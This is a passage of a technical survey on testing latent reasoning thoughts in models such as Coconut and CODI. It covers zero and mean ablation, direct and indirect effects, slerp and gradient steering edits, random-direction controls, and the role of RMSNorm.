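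Some measurements are much less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks attention heads by how likely they are to take over when another head fails. When heads are removed one at a time, the ranking's score (where 0.5 is chance) ranges from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with the mean. When heads are removed in combination, the score is between 0.941 and 0.974 across four replacement values.

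Replacing a state with its mean is a fairly lenient test of whether the state matters. If it doesn't matter, any value it takes on real inputs should work equally well as a replacement. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that this requirement was much harder to meet than passing the mean-replacement test.

### Zeroing one latent thought

Li and colleagues overwrite one latent thought at a time with zeros, let the model recompute the later ones, and measure the fraction of answers that change (the flip rate). On GSM8K, several of their models reach flip rates of about 0.1 to 0.2 or higher. On CommonsenseQA, most rates stay below 0.1. The highest rate often comes from overwriting a middle thought. Coconut generally has a higher flip rate than CODI on the same base model, and stronger base models have lower rates.

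To check that zeros were not responsible for this pattern, Li and colleagues compared six replacement values: zeros, the overall mean, the mean for that step, the original state plus noise, and each of the two means plus noise. They show the comparison for one model, CODI on a Llama with 1 billion parameters. The profile across the six thoughts looked similar under all six values, although the milder ones flipped fewer answers. They then chose zeros, because zeros need no tuning and because the strength of the edit supposedly does not depend on the size of a model's hidden states. The second reason is wrong, because replacing a vector with zeros moves it by exactly its own length, so the edit is larger in a model with longer states. Li and colleagues also warn that zeroing may produce off-distribution states.

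Other results show how large that problem can be. Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, replaced all the latent thoughts at once in a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B and tested it on the logic puzzles of ProsQA. The share of answers that changed was

- 36.91% with zeros
- 1.40% with random noise of the same length as the original states
- 0.39% with the mean for each position.

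A test using only zeros would have suggested that the model relies heavily on its thoughts. Replacing the thoughts with their mean removes everything specific to the question and changes about one answer in 256. The truncation results in the previous section support the lower figure, since Dilgren and Wiegreffe's CODI model on the same base gave nearly all its ProsQA answers with no thoughts. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* that a GPT-2 version of CODI scored 80.0% on these puzzles with or without its thoughts. Replacing the six thoughts with zeros evidently does more harm than removing them.

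This does not directly contradict Li and colleagues, who replaced single thoughts, used other datasets, and claimed only that the shape of the profile is stable. But it means their flip rates are upper limits on how much the answers depend on a thought's information. On GSM8K the true figure is probably not close to zero, because Aswal and colleagues' CODI model fell from 41.8% to 25.6% on arithmetic when they removed its thoughts.

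Li and colleagues also take the gap between their two datasets as evidence that arithmetic depends more on latent computation than commonsense questions do. The answer format could explain part of the gap. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a model guessing at random would repeat its old answer about one time in five, while on GSM8K it has to produce a number. To separate subject from format, Jin and colleagues trained two Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems, one to write the number and one to choose between two candidates. They replaced all thoughts with noise at successive points in training, and found that the flip rate rose over training for the model that wrote the number and fell for the model that chose between candidates.

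*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tests several replacements in four models that produce latent vectors about an image before answering. For every model and dataset, at least one uninformative replacement kept accuracy within 2 percentage points of normal. By Li and Janson's argument, one such replacement is enough to show that accuracy on that dataset hardly depends on the vectors' information about the particular image, even if the other replacements greatly reduce it. Individual answers could still have changed, with gains and losses roughly cancelling out.

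### Replacements that test one value at a time

The strongest evidence about what a particular thought contains comes from replacements designed around a hypothesis. Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues used such replacements on a CODI model built on Llama-3.2-1B and reported the results in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, a forum post from a short research sprint. They wrote 20 problem templates and filled them with numbers from 1 to 10. In one template, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate values are 3 + 5 = 8 and 8 · 2 = 16, and the answer is 8 + 16 = 24. The logit lens showed the first value at the third latent vector and the second at the fifth.

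They then overwrote one vector at a time with one of three replacements: an average over other problems with the same intermediate values, an average over problems with different intermediate values, or a random vector. At the third and fifth vectors, the same-value average left accuracy unchanged, while the different-value average clearly lowered it. Neither average had any effect at the other positions. Because the two averages are equally artificial, the difference between their effects is hard to explain as a response to an unnatural vector.

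A change in accuracy shows only that something went wrong, so Cywinski and colleagues also checked whether the new answer was the one the inserted value implies. If the fifth vector now stands for 20 instead of 16, the team's total should be 8 + 20 = 28. The model gave such answers much more often than with a random vector in the same place, but not very often, since the question still implied the original answer.

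That comparison with a random vector is necessary because a disturbance can produce the hoped-for answer by accident. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) takes inserted states that had recovered a solution and turns them step by step toward a random direction. Success falls steadily as the states turn, but 20.7% of the insertions still succeed when the direction is completely random, so about a fifth of the effect came from disturbance alone.

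To test whether the latent vectors were sufficient to produce the answer, Cywinski and colleagues replaced the question's activations with their average over 50 versions of the same template with different numbers. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% for the undisturbed model. Latent vectors averaged over other problems with the same intermediate values worked equally well, but averages over problems with different values did not improve accuracy. The two intermediate values therefore seem to account for nearly everything useful in the latent vectors on these templates, though the vectors alone recover well under half of the model's normal accuracy.

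### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose the replacement v is settled. Let h̃_(t+1), …, h̃_T be the later thoughts that the model computes after receiving v instead of h_t. Three edited answers are then possible:

y_total = g(x, h_1, …, h_(t−1), v, h̃_(t+1), …, h̃_T)

y_direct = g(x, h_1, …, h_(t−1), v, h_(t+1), …, h_T)

y_indirect = g(x, h_1, …, h_(t−1), h_t, h̃_(t+1), …, h̃_T)

The total effect is the change from the original answer y to y_total, and it includes every route from thought t to the answer. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter replaces h_t with v but freezes the later thoughts, so the answer can change only through its direct dependence on thought t. For the indirect effect, the experimenter recomputes the later thoughts using v, then computes the answer from those thoughts and the original h_t.

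The arithmetic task shows how far the three can differ. On the input (3, 7, 4), s2 is 22 and the answer is 39. Suppose we overwrite thought 2 with a state that stands for s2 = 28, which would make the answer 13. What happens depends on how the model has arranged its computation:

| Arrangement | Total | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer takes s2 from thought 2 | 13 | 13 | 39 |
| Thought 3 copies s2 from thought 2, and the answer takes it from thought 3 | 13 | 39 | 13 |
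| Thought 3 works out s2 from the question, and the answer takes it from thought 3 | 39 | 39 | 39 |

An experimenter who only froze the later thoughts could not tell the second arrangement from the third, and would wrongly conclude that thought 2 is idle in the second. Only recomputing them would not distinguish the first arrangement from the second. The direct and indirect effects also need not add up to the total effect. If a model used s2 = 28 only when thoughts 2 and 3 agreed on it, and otherwise went back to the question, the total effect would be to change the answer to 13, while the direct and indirect effects would both be zero.

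Freezing, unlike recomputing, can leave the states inconsistent with each other. In the second arrangement, the frozen run contains a thought 2 that stands for 28 and a thought 3 that stands for 22, a combination the model would never produce by itself. A surprising answer may then come from this inconsistency.

Most published work on latent thoughts measures the total effect. *CALR* (2026) is a rare example that measures the indirect effect. Its model produces 32 latent vectors in four blocks of eight, and a separate reader network turns them into an answer. To test whether later blocks use earlier ones, the researchers replace the earlier blocks only in the copy fed back to the model. The model then regenerates the remaining blocks, and the reader receives the original early blocks with the new late ones. Replacing the early blocks with zeros tests whether the model relies on the feedback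 at all, and replacing them with blocks from another problem tests whether it relies on their content. The next phase of training starts when both replacements lower accuracy by at least 3 percentage points in two successive checks, or at a fixed deadline. Each check uses 200 problems, so 3 points is only six problems, although the researchers average the results over three cut points.

"Frozen" also needs a more exact description than it usually gets. Chang and colleagues edit cached latent vectors, which suggests that the other thoughts stay unchanged. But if the model then processes the edited sequence again, later positions still attend to the edited one, so their keys and values change even though their input vectors do not. A fully frozen run has to hold those keys and values fixed as well.

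### A position that matters but that the answer hardly reads

Liang and Pan ran two experiments on the arithmetic task whose results seem to contradict each other. In the first, they paired inputs with the same x3 but different values of s2, such as (3, 7, 4) and (3, 9, 4). They replaced the first run's state with the second's at one position at a time, then let the first run continue. In the second experiment, they overwrote no states but blocked the answer position's attention to all but one of the opening marker, the six thoughts and the closing marker at a time. They kept only examples that the model normally gets right, so accuracy without any blocking is 100%.

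| Position | Answer changes after swap | Answer becomes the donor's | Accuracy if the answer can read only this position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 98.7% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 97.5% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 91.0% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 3 | about half | not given | 94% |
| Thought 4 | not given | not given | 80% |
| Thought 5 | not given | 0.5% | 47% |
| Thought 6 | not given | 0% | 28% |
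| Closing marker | not given | 0% | 4% |

Swapping the state at the opening marker changes almost every answer, and nine times out of ten the model gives the answer that the new s2 implies. But when the opening marker is the only one the answer position can read, accuracy is 4.9%, hardly better than the 3.8% when it can read none.

Recomputation explains both numbers. The model computes the first thought from the state at the opening marker, and the other thoughts after it. Swapping that state gives the model a new s2 before any thought exists, so all six thoughts are based on the new value, and the model gets that value from them when it answers. The swap therefore measures a total effect, which is nearly as large as it could be. The direct effect is nearly absent, according to the attention test, which measures something close to it. If the thoughts had been frozen, the same swap would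 probably have changed very few answers.

The late thoughts show the opposite pattern. From thought 5 alone, the model reaches 47% accuracy, but swapping that thought almost never produces the donor's answer. The first four thoughts still hold the original s2, and the model can use it from there when it answers.

Blocking attention introduces its own bias. Liang and Pan set the blocked attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which shifts the blocked positions' weight to the remaining ones. A single unblocked thought may therefore influence the answer more than it does in an ordinary run. The 97% for thought 2 shows that this thought contains enough information for the answer, but the model may not normally rely on it.

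The latent thoughts don't carry x3, the other input to the final step. After Liang and Pan doubled x3 (modulo 50), restoring the original states at the latent thoughts recovered none of the answers, while restoring the state at the answer position after the second layer recovered all of them. The donor and recipient therefore had to share x3, because a swap between inputs with different values of x3 would have produced an answer that was correct for neither.

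### Does influence skip steps?

Li and colleagues use overwriting to map which thoughts influence which. They set thought t to zero, let the model recompute the later thoughts, stop at a later thought s, and measure how much the predicted answer has changed at that point:

W(t, s) = average over questions of KL(P_s ‖ P_s after h_t ← 0), for t < s

Here P_s is the model's distribution over the answer when it must answer after thought s. They average the divergence over the tokens of the correct answer, supplying the earlier tokens each time so that random variation in wording doesn't affect the result. With six thoughts, W has 15 entries. To draw W as a graph, they drop entries below a tenth of the largest and keep only the strongest arrow out of each thought.

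For written reasoning on GSM8K, the graph is close to a chain, with each step mainly influencing the next. In all three base models, at least 60% of the total weight lies between neighbouring steps, compared with 33% (5/15) if all 15 entries were equal. The latent reasoning models have clearly lower shares, and many of their arrows skip steps. In Coconut, arrows often run from early thoughts straight to the last one. Li and colleagues conclude that influence in latent reasoning often bypasses the steps in between.

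The matrix can't establish that, because its entries are total effects. If each thought depends only on the one before it, setting thought 1 to zero disrupts every later thought, so the answer changes at s = 6 as well as at s = 2. If the undisturbed model's confidence in its answer also rises with each thought, the change will be largest at s = 6. The graph would then show an arrow from thought 1 to thought 6, although all the influence passed through thoughts 2 to 5. To test for a shortcut, an experimenter would have to zero thought 1, hold thoughts 2 to 5 at their original values, and check whether the answer at s = 6 still changes.

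Latent and written reasoning are also hard to compare because the same edit affects them differently. A zeroed latent thought is passed in full to the next position, whereas zeroing a last-layer state in a written chain can only change a token, and one changed token in a long text may have mostly local effects. The graphs for the two kinds of model differ, but part of that difference may come from how the edit reaches later positions.

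### Editing the fed-back vector or the cache

The model's layers use a latent thought to compute the next thought and to cache keys and values for later positions, including the answer. Editing the fed-back vector before the model processes it changes both the next thought and the cache. Editing the cached keys and values after the last thought has been computed changes only what the answer tokens attend to, so it measures a direct effect even if the experimenter didn't intend to freeze the later thoughts.

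Cywinski and colleagues tried two versions of the first kind of edit at the fifth latent vector. One replaced only the vector. The other also replaced the residual stream at that position in every layer, which removes what the position would have gathered from the original question through attention. Both versions produced the expected new answer much more often than a random vector did.

Another small set of forum experiments on CODI compared editing the fed-back vectors with editing the cached keys and values, using the average difference between two latent vectors as the edit. Adding this difference to the fed-back vectors lowered accuracy for most positions, much as adding a random vector would. Adding it to the cached keys and values just before the answer raised accuracy for some pairs of vectors and lowered it for most. The experimenter tried many pairs at several strengths, so a few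 improvements could easily be luck.

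## What does a small change of direction test?

A small change of direction tests whether the output responds to a particular direction at a particular position. The experimenter chooses the direction in advance, turns the vector slightly toward it while keeping nearly all of the original, and checks whether the output changes as expected. Removing a state, by contrast, shows whether the model can reach the same answer without it. Direction-change experiments are easy to over-interpret because, even when the output changes as expected, the vector may have contained nothing useful before the edit.

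### Turning a vector without changing its length

Adding some of a target vector t to a state z turns z toward t but also changes its length, so either change could explain a new answer. Spherical interpolation, or slerp, changes only the direction. It comes from a 1985 paper by Ken Shoemake on computer animation, and *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the norm-preserving ways to steer a language model.

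To derive it, scale both vectors to length 1, so that u = z/‖z‖ and w = t/‖t‖, and let θ be the angle between them. Then split w into a part along u and a part at right angles to u:

w = cos θ · u + sin θ · n

Here n has length 1 and is perpendicular to u. Turning u by an angle φ toward w gives cos φ · u + sin φ · n. To go a fraction α of the way, set φ = αθ. Solving the first equation for n and substituting gives the usual formula:

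slerp(u, w; α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] · u + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] · w

The edited state is this vector multiplied by the original length, z′ = ‖z‖ · slerp(u, w; α). The formula fails only when sin θ is zero, meaning the two vectors point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions.

The angle between z = (2, 0) and t = (0, 5) is 90°. With α = 0.1, z turns 9° toward t and becomes 2 · (cos 9°, sin 9°), or about (1.975, 0.313). Its length is still 2, and the target's length of 5 doesn't affect the result. Mixing the vectors in a straight line, as 0.9z + 0.1t, would give (1.8, 0.5), which is shorter, at about 1.87, and has turned by 15.5°.

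The distance between the old and new states is

‖z′ − z‖ = 2‖z‖ sin(αθ/2)

which is 0.314 in this example, or 16% of the vector's length. The distance depends on θ as well as α. With α = 0.1, a vector moves by 5% of its length if the target is 30° away and by 26% if the target is 150° away. Two experiments with the same α may therefore differ fivefold in the size of the edit, and a report that gives α without θ leaves the size unknown.

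Slerp is the shortest way to turn a hidden state to a given angle from the target while keeping its length. Nguyen and colleagues show that it also does the least damage to other features, but only if a move of a given size is equally harmful in every direction. They argue that this condition does not hold in language models, whose hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Two edits to the second latent thought

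Chang and colleagues edit the second of six latent thoughts, z_2, which they consider a causal hub. Their first edit is a slerp toward an anchor vector t:

z_2′ = ‖z_2‖ · slerp(z_2/‖z_2‖, t/‖t‖; α)

The method stores the latent thoughts of training problems and compares the last hidden state of the new question with these vectors. It then uses the final latent thought of the most similar problem as the anchor t. The edit therefore turns an early latent thought about the new question toward the final latent thought about the stored problem.

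Their second edit is a single gradient step. Let L be the loss on the correct answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the edit goes the other way:

z_2′ = z_2 − η‖z_2‖ · ∇L / (‖∇L‖ + ε)

The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. The gradient is divided by its own length, so the vector always moves by a fraction η of the vector's length, however steep the loss is.

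Chang and colleagues call both edits norm-preserving, but this is true only of the slerp. The gradient step limits how far the vector moves, and its length can still change. If φ is the angle between z_2 and the step, then

‖z_2′‖ = ‖z_2‖ · √(1 + η² + 2η cos φ)

With η = 0.2, a step at right angles to the vector lengthens it by about 2%, because √1.04 is about 1.02. A step along the vector would lengthen it by 20%, and a step backward would shorten it by 20%. Their general algorithm includes a normalising step for these edits, but as written it pulls the vector toward a length of 1 instead of its original length. Rescaling the result to the original length would fix this. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) points out that adding a vector and then restoring the original length gives the same result as a spherical edit at the same angle.

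The best settings on GSM8K were α = 0.10 and η = 0.20. At these settings, the slerp turns the thought by 9° if the anchor is at right angles to it. A gradient step at right angles to the thought turns it by 11.3°, about a quarter further.

| Intervention | Flip rate | Log-probability shift |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six thoughts | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Turn thought 2 toward the anchor | 21.5% | +0.85 |
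| Gradient step on thought 2 | 24.1% | +1.02 |

A shift of +0.85 multiplies the probability of the target answer by 2.3, and a shift of +1.02 multiplies it by 2.8. Chang and colleagues also used the two edits to improve their models. Across three base models, three sets of arithmetic problems and the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA, accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 percentage points. (Whether such small gains exceed chance depends on the number of test questions.)

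### Many flips, small gains

Strangely, an edit can change almost a quarter of a model's answers and make the correct answer nearly three times as likely, yet raise accuracy by less than two points. The largest gain came from the gradient step on the Qwen3-8B version of Coconut, where accuracy rose from 50.4% to 52.2%. If the flip rate of 24.1% applies to this model, at most 13% of its answers went from wrong to right, and if that many did, nearly as many went from right to wrong. Alternatively, most of the flips may have been from one wrong answer to another.

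Unlike Chang and colleagues, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*. They sampled 32 written solutions per question, learned which directions in the hidden states distinguish successful solutions from failed ones, and pushed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along those directions as it reasoned. On GSM8K, 38.7% of the wrong answers became right and 3.3% of the right answers became wrong, so accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. On a set of logic puzzles, 57.8% of the wrong answers became right, but 17.9% of the right ones became wrong. The model had been right about three-quarters of the time, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. About 28% of all answers changed between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by only 1.4 points.

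A similar cancellation could explain the slerp results of Chang and colleagues. It is a less natural explanation for the gradient step, because a step that makes the correct answer more likely shouldn't often turn right answers into wrong ones. The flip-rate and accuracy experiments may have used different gradients. Computing the gradient from the known correct answer is legitimate in a causal test, but it would leak the answer to the model in an accuracy test. Chang and colleagues do not say where the gradient's target comes from at test time. If it was the model's own first answer, the step would mostly have reinforced that answer, and one would expect a small gain.

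### Twice as many flips as removing everything

The flip rates and log-probabilities support Chang and colleagues' conclusion that latent thoughts are steerable. But the comparison with removal makes it hard to accept their further claim that latent sequences encode robust reasoning trajectories.

If the flip rates for removal and for the gradient step cover the same model and questions, at least 24.1 − 10.7 = 13.4% of answers change under the gradient step but stay the same when the thoughts are removed. The model didn't need the thoughts to answer those questions as it did, and the gradient step may have added the information that changed its answers.

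Alternatively, a model may use a thought when one is available and manage without it otherwise. Suppose the small arithmetic model from earlier takes s2 from thought 2 if there is one, and works it out from the question if there isn't. Removing the thoughts then doesn't change the answer, but an edit that turns the thought's 22 into 28 changes the answer from 39 to 13, because the model was using that value. A flip rate above the removal rate is therefore compatible with both accounts.

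To tell them apart, an experimenter can check whether the effect of an edit depends on what the model has to compute next. If the edit replaces 22 with 28, the answer should be 13 when x3 is 4 and 41 when x3 is 5. If the edit only pushes the model toward outputting 13, it should favour 13 in both cases.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran a test of this kind on a model that tracks a state through a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of that bit at one written token, without changing the token, and looked at the model's next prediction. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after equally complex edits in random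 directions. When they kept the edit and changed the next move, the prediction changed accordingly. The edits to GSM8K thoughts have not passed a test like this, and one would be hard to devise without knowing which intermediate values the model should hold.

In the slerp edit, the anchor comes from another problem, which usually has a different answer. Transferring that problem's reasoning should make the correct answer to the current problem less likely, but the edit raised that answer's log-probability by 0.85. One explanation is that final thoughts share something across problems, such as a signal that the reasoning is complete and the answer can follow. Anchors from randomly chosen problems would test this. If they worked as well as anchors from similar problems, the content of the retrieved solution would be irrelevant.

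### A gradient finds a sensitive direction almost anywhere

The gradient edit has a more basic weakness, which comes from the number of dimensions. For a small move δ, the change in the log-probability of an answer a is roughly

Δ log p(a) ≈ δ · ∇ log p(a)

A small change δ of a given length has the largest effect when it points along the gradient. A random direction in d dimensions has a typical component of 1/√d along any fixed direction. Qwen3-8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, and √4,096 is 64, so a gradient step has about 64 times the effect of a typical random step of the same length. This ratio is the same for any smooth function of 4,096 variables, whether or not the edited vector encodes any reasoning.

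A small gradient step can change the output of a network that has learned nothing. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks with random weights and a single number as output in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021). With high probability, one gradient step of about 1/√d of the input's length changes the sign of the output, where d is the input's dimension. In 4,096 dimensions this is 1.6%, while the edit to the second thought uses 20%. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extends the result to networks with more layers. A trained transformer is a different kind of function and may be harder to disturb, but these theorems show that success with a gradient step is not evidence of learned reasoning.

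An input vector optimised over many steps, instead of one, can encode a long text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) reports that one such vector made Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a chosen text of up to 1,568 tokens. This also worked with nearly 800 random tokens, which the model could not have guessed from its knowledge of language. A latent thought also enters the model as an input vector at one position. If optimisation can write hundreds of random tokens into such a vector, it can surely write in one number.

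A useful control would be a gradient step of the same size toward an arbitrary wrong answer, such as 83 when the correct answer is 55. If this makes 83 as likely as the original step made 55, then a step at that position can promote any answer, and the success with 55 doesn't show anything special about the original thought. If the step toward 55 works much better, the thought or some other part of the run was probably already pushing the model toward 55. The experimenter would still have to repeat the test with the thought blanked out to find out which.

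### Random directions at the same angle

The slerp edit doesn't use a gradient, so the more relevant control is a turn of the same size in a random direction. The experimenter draws a random vector, removes the part that lies along z, and scales the rest to length 1 to get n. The control edit is

z′ = cos β · z + sin β · ‖z‖ · n

where β is the angle of the real edit. What has to match is this angle, αθ, and not α alone. Since a random vector in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to z, using α = 0.1 for both would give a control of about 9° whatever the angle of the real edit.

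Chang and colleagues report no control with random turns of the same size. If such turns also changed about 21.5% of answers, the flip rate would just show that the model is fragile at that position. If they changed only 1%, the direction of the edit would matter. The log-probability shift is somewhat informative even without this control, because random turns should raise the correct answer's log-probability about as often as they lower it, and large ones should mostly lower it. Disturbance alone could explain the flip rate, but it would not easily explain an average shift of +0.85.

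Comparing with one random vector is not enough, since some directions have much more effect than others. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) turned hidden states by set angles in this way and measured the response near the end of the network. By one measure, the most sensitive direction they tried was about 70 times as sensitive as the least. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compares the chosen direction with each of five random vectors for each model. Its main effect, in standardised units, ranged from 4.84 to 5.06 across the random vectors, so the conclusion did not depend on which of them was used.

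Purely random vectors may also be too weak a control, because real hidden states vary mostly in certain directions and a random vector largely misses them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore add a stricter control. They build a concept direction by averaging the differences between the hidden states of paired sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They build the control the same way from randomly paired texts, so it resembles the concept direction in everything except the concept. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) describes a related mistake. A direction from the original state to another real state contains the original state with a minus sign, so it is unfair to compare it with directions that don't. Using the difference between two other states avoids this.

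Shih and colleagues show that when the only control is a random vector, an effect can look specific to one direction when it isn't. They added a vector that represents a task, such as translating English into Spanish, to the hidden state of a model whose prompt contained scrambled examples of the task. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the effect of copying in the states from a correct prompt at that layer and all later ones. For translation in Llama, the task's own vector scored 0.82, and four other vectors of the same length scored between −0.32 and 0.09. For changing verbs from present to past in Qwen, the task's vector scored 0.54 and a random vector scored 0.18. However, the effect in Qwen was not specific to the task's vector, because three meaningful vectors of the same length, one of which belonged to a different task, scored between 0.61 and 0.67.

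### What a dose-response curve adds

Repeating the edit at several angles in the chosen direction, the opposite direction and random directions gives a dose-response curve for each direction. A single angle gives only one point on each curve.

If the model uses the direction as a graded quantity, small turns should have effects roughly in proportion to their angle, and turning the other way should reverse them. If the answer stays the same up to some angle and then changes abruptly, the edit has probably moved the state out of a region where all states have the same effect on the answer. If turns in the chosen direction and in random directions have equal effects at large angles, edits of that size are probably just disrupting the model's computation.

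Regions of the second kind are common. In the forum report *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim turned early-layer states of GPT-2 small in random directions without changing their length, and the output barely changed until the turn reached about 40°. If latent thoughts behave similarly, random turns of 9° to 11° would change very few answers, and the edits of Chang and colleagues would compare well with a random control. But they may not, since a latent thought is a fed-back state in a different model. Heimersheim also found that turns toward other real states had more effect than random ones, though he later became less confident in this because the choice of baseline may explain much of it.

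Tilting a direction is another way to vary how much of it an edit applies. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared single concept directions with mixtures of two. In their averages, an even mixture has to go about 6% further than a single direction to get the same response, after adjusting for each direction's sensitivity, compared with about 1% for random directions. The extra distance shrinks steadily as they rotate the concept directions toward random ones. If the model uses a direction, that direction's effect should also weaken steadily as the experimenter tilts it.

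The doses should also include changes as small as those that occur naturally in the model. The task vectors of Shih and colleagues were 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's states on correct and scrambled prompts in Llama, and 77 times in Qwen. When they shrank the vectors to the length of that difference, the effects fell from 0.82 to 0.02 and from 0.54 to 0.01. Even a turn of 9° is a large change if the second latent thought normally varies by only 3° between problems.

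Chang and colleagues nearly produced a dose-response curve when they chose their settings by plotting one Coconut model's accuracy for values of α and η between 0.05 and 0.25. But accuracy combines gains and losses, and they included no random direction for comparison. They would have answered most of the questions raised here if they had also measured flip rates and log-probability shifts in the same sweep and tested a few random directions.

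### Edits that barely moved Coconut

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion. They call Coconut's latent thoughts placeholders, partly because small directed edits to them had so little effect.

Their edits start from a linear probe at each layer, trained to recognise a concept such as a happy as opposed to a neutral tone. The probe computes a score s(e) = w · e + b from a state e and converts it into a probability. The edit is the smallest change that brings this probability down to a chosen threshold. Because the probe is linear, the shortest route is straight along w:

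e′ = e − [(s(e) − s_0) / ‖w‖] · w/‖w‖

where s_0 is the score at the threshold. If the score has to fall from 3 to −2 and w has length 5, the state moves by a distance of 1. Nothing keeps its length fixed. They edit a layer only if its probe is accurate enough and the state is clearly on the wrong side of the threshold.

Zhang and colleagues trained four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the logic puzzles of PrOntoQA, either with written reasoning or with five latent thoughts. Then they asked the models for opinions on various topics and tried to make the replies sound happy by editing the states of the written reasoning, the latent thoughts, or every generated token. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged to sound happy before and after the edit.

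| Model | Written reasoning | Coconut thoughts | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 26 → 100 | 3 → 3.75 | 26.25 → 100 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.25 → 46.75 | 22 → 17.75 | 15.75 → 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8 → 93.75 | 7.5 → 9.5 | 5.25 → 100 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 22 → 75.25 | 7.5 → 6.25 | 4.25 → 100 |

Editing the written reasoning raised the figure by 15.5 to 86 points. Editing the latent thoughts changed it by −4 to +2 points and made the replies less happy in two of the four models. The last column shows that the probe's directions can control tone when the edit covers the reply's own tokens.

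The comparison between the first two columns is uneven, though, because five latent thoughts occupy five positions, while up to five written steps can run to dozens of tokens, each with its own edit. Editing written reasoning can also change its words. A cheerful first step stays in the context and makes a cheerful reply more likely. If the output given to GPT-4o included the written steps, they may also have counted directly toward the score.

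Coconut training had also damaged some of the models' writing. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for less fluent text. For Llama 3 8B it was 238 with Coconut and 11 without, so a judge might have found little recognisable tone in its replies. Poor fluency can't fully explain why the edits didn't make replies happier, because they also didn't work on Llama 2 7B, which wrote about as fluently with Coconut (9.7) as without it (10.1).

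It is also unclear how strong the edits to the latent thoughts were. The published results include success rates, but not how far each state moved or how often a latent thought met the conditions for an edit. Zhang and colleagues found that latent thoughts lie far from the embeddings of ordinary tokens. A probe that works on ordinary text may therefore be unreliable on latent thoughts, and an edit that meets the probe's target may have little effect on the later layers.

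### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers' conclusions conflict, but their measurements are compatible. Chang and colleagues found directions at one latent position that change arithmetic answers. Zhang and colleagues found that certain other directions at five latent positions don't change the tone of an opinion. A model could easily show both results, because a gradient finds the direction to which the output is most sensitive, whereas a probe finds a direction that separates two groups of states, whether or not any later computation uses it.

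The training differs as well. Chang and colleagues' models learned to solve arithmetic problems with latent thoughts, and truncation suggests that the thoughts contribute on such problems. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on PrOntoQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's small models gave nearly all the same answers without any latent thoughts. A model trained that way may learn to ignore its latent positions. Even if it uses them for logic, nothing in the training would teach it to store a cheerful tone there. Insensitivity to tone edits is therefore weak evidence that latent thoughts are placeholders during reasoning.

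Swapping the methods would show which difference matters. One experiment would apply a gradient step toward a happy reply at the latent positions of Zhang and colleagues' Coconut models. If the tone changed easily, the positions can influence the reply and the probe's direction was the problem. If even the gradient step failed, the reply would depend little on those positions. The other experiment would train a probe to read an intermediate value in the arithmetic models, make the smallest edit that changes the reading, and check whether the model gives the answer the new value implies, as Cywinski and colleagues did with averaged vectors. Success would be much better evidence that the thoughts do the arithmetic than a gradient toward the answer can provide, because the edit targets a step of the reasoning and not the answer.

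## Does keeping the length keep the state realistic?

Preserving a vector's length fixes only one of its properties. A hidden state in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so an edit can keep the length exactly the same and still create a state unlike any the model produces on real inputs. Length does matter indirectly, because a transformer discards it at one step and uses it at the next.

### What a vector's length does

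Before each attention or feed-forward block, most current models rescale the hidden state with an operation called RMSNorm:

Norm(h) = g ⊙ h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h_1² + … + h_d²) / d)

Here g is a learned list of weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Doubling h also doubles RMS(h), so Norm(c·h) = Norm(h) for any positive c, and the block's input contains no trace of the length. However, the model then adds the block's output f to the state as it was before normalisation. If we scale the state by c, the sum is

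c·h + f(Norm(c·h)) = c·h + f(Norm(h)) = c·[h + f(Norm(h))/c]

The next normalisation removes the c in front of the bracket, so scaling a state by c has the same effect on the following block as leaving the state unchanged and dividing the last block's contribution by c. The same is true for every later block at that position.

Suppose the state is (10, 0) and the next block adds (0, 2). This turns the state by 11.3°. The same addition would turn a state twice as long by 5.7° and one half as long by 21.8°. So the longer a state is, the less the later layers can change its direction.

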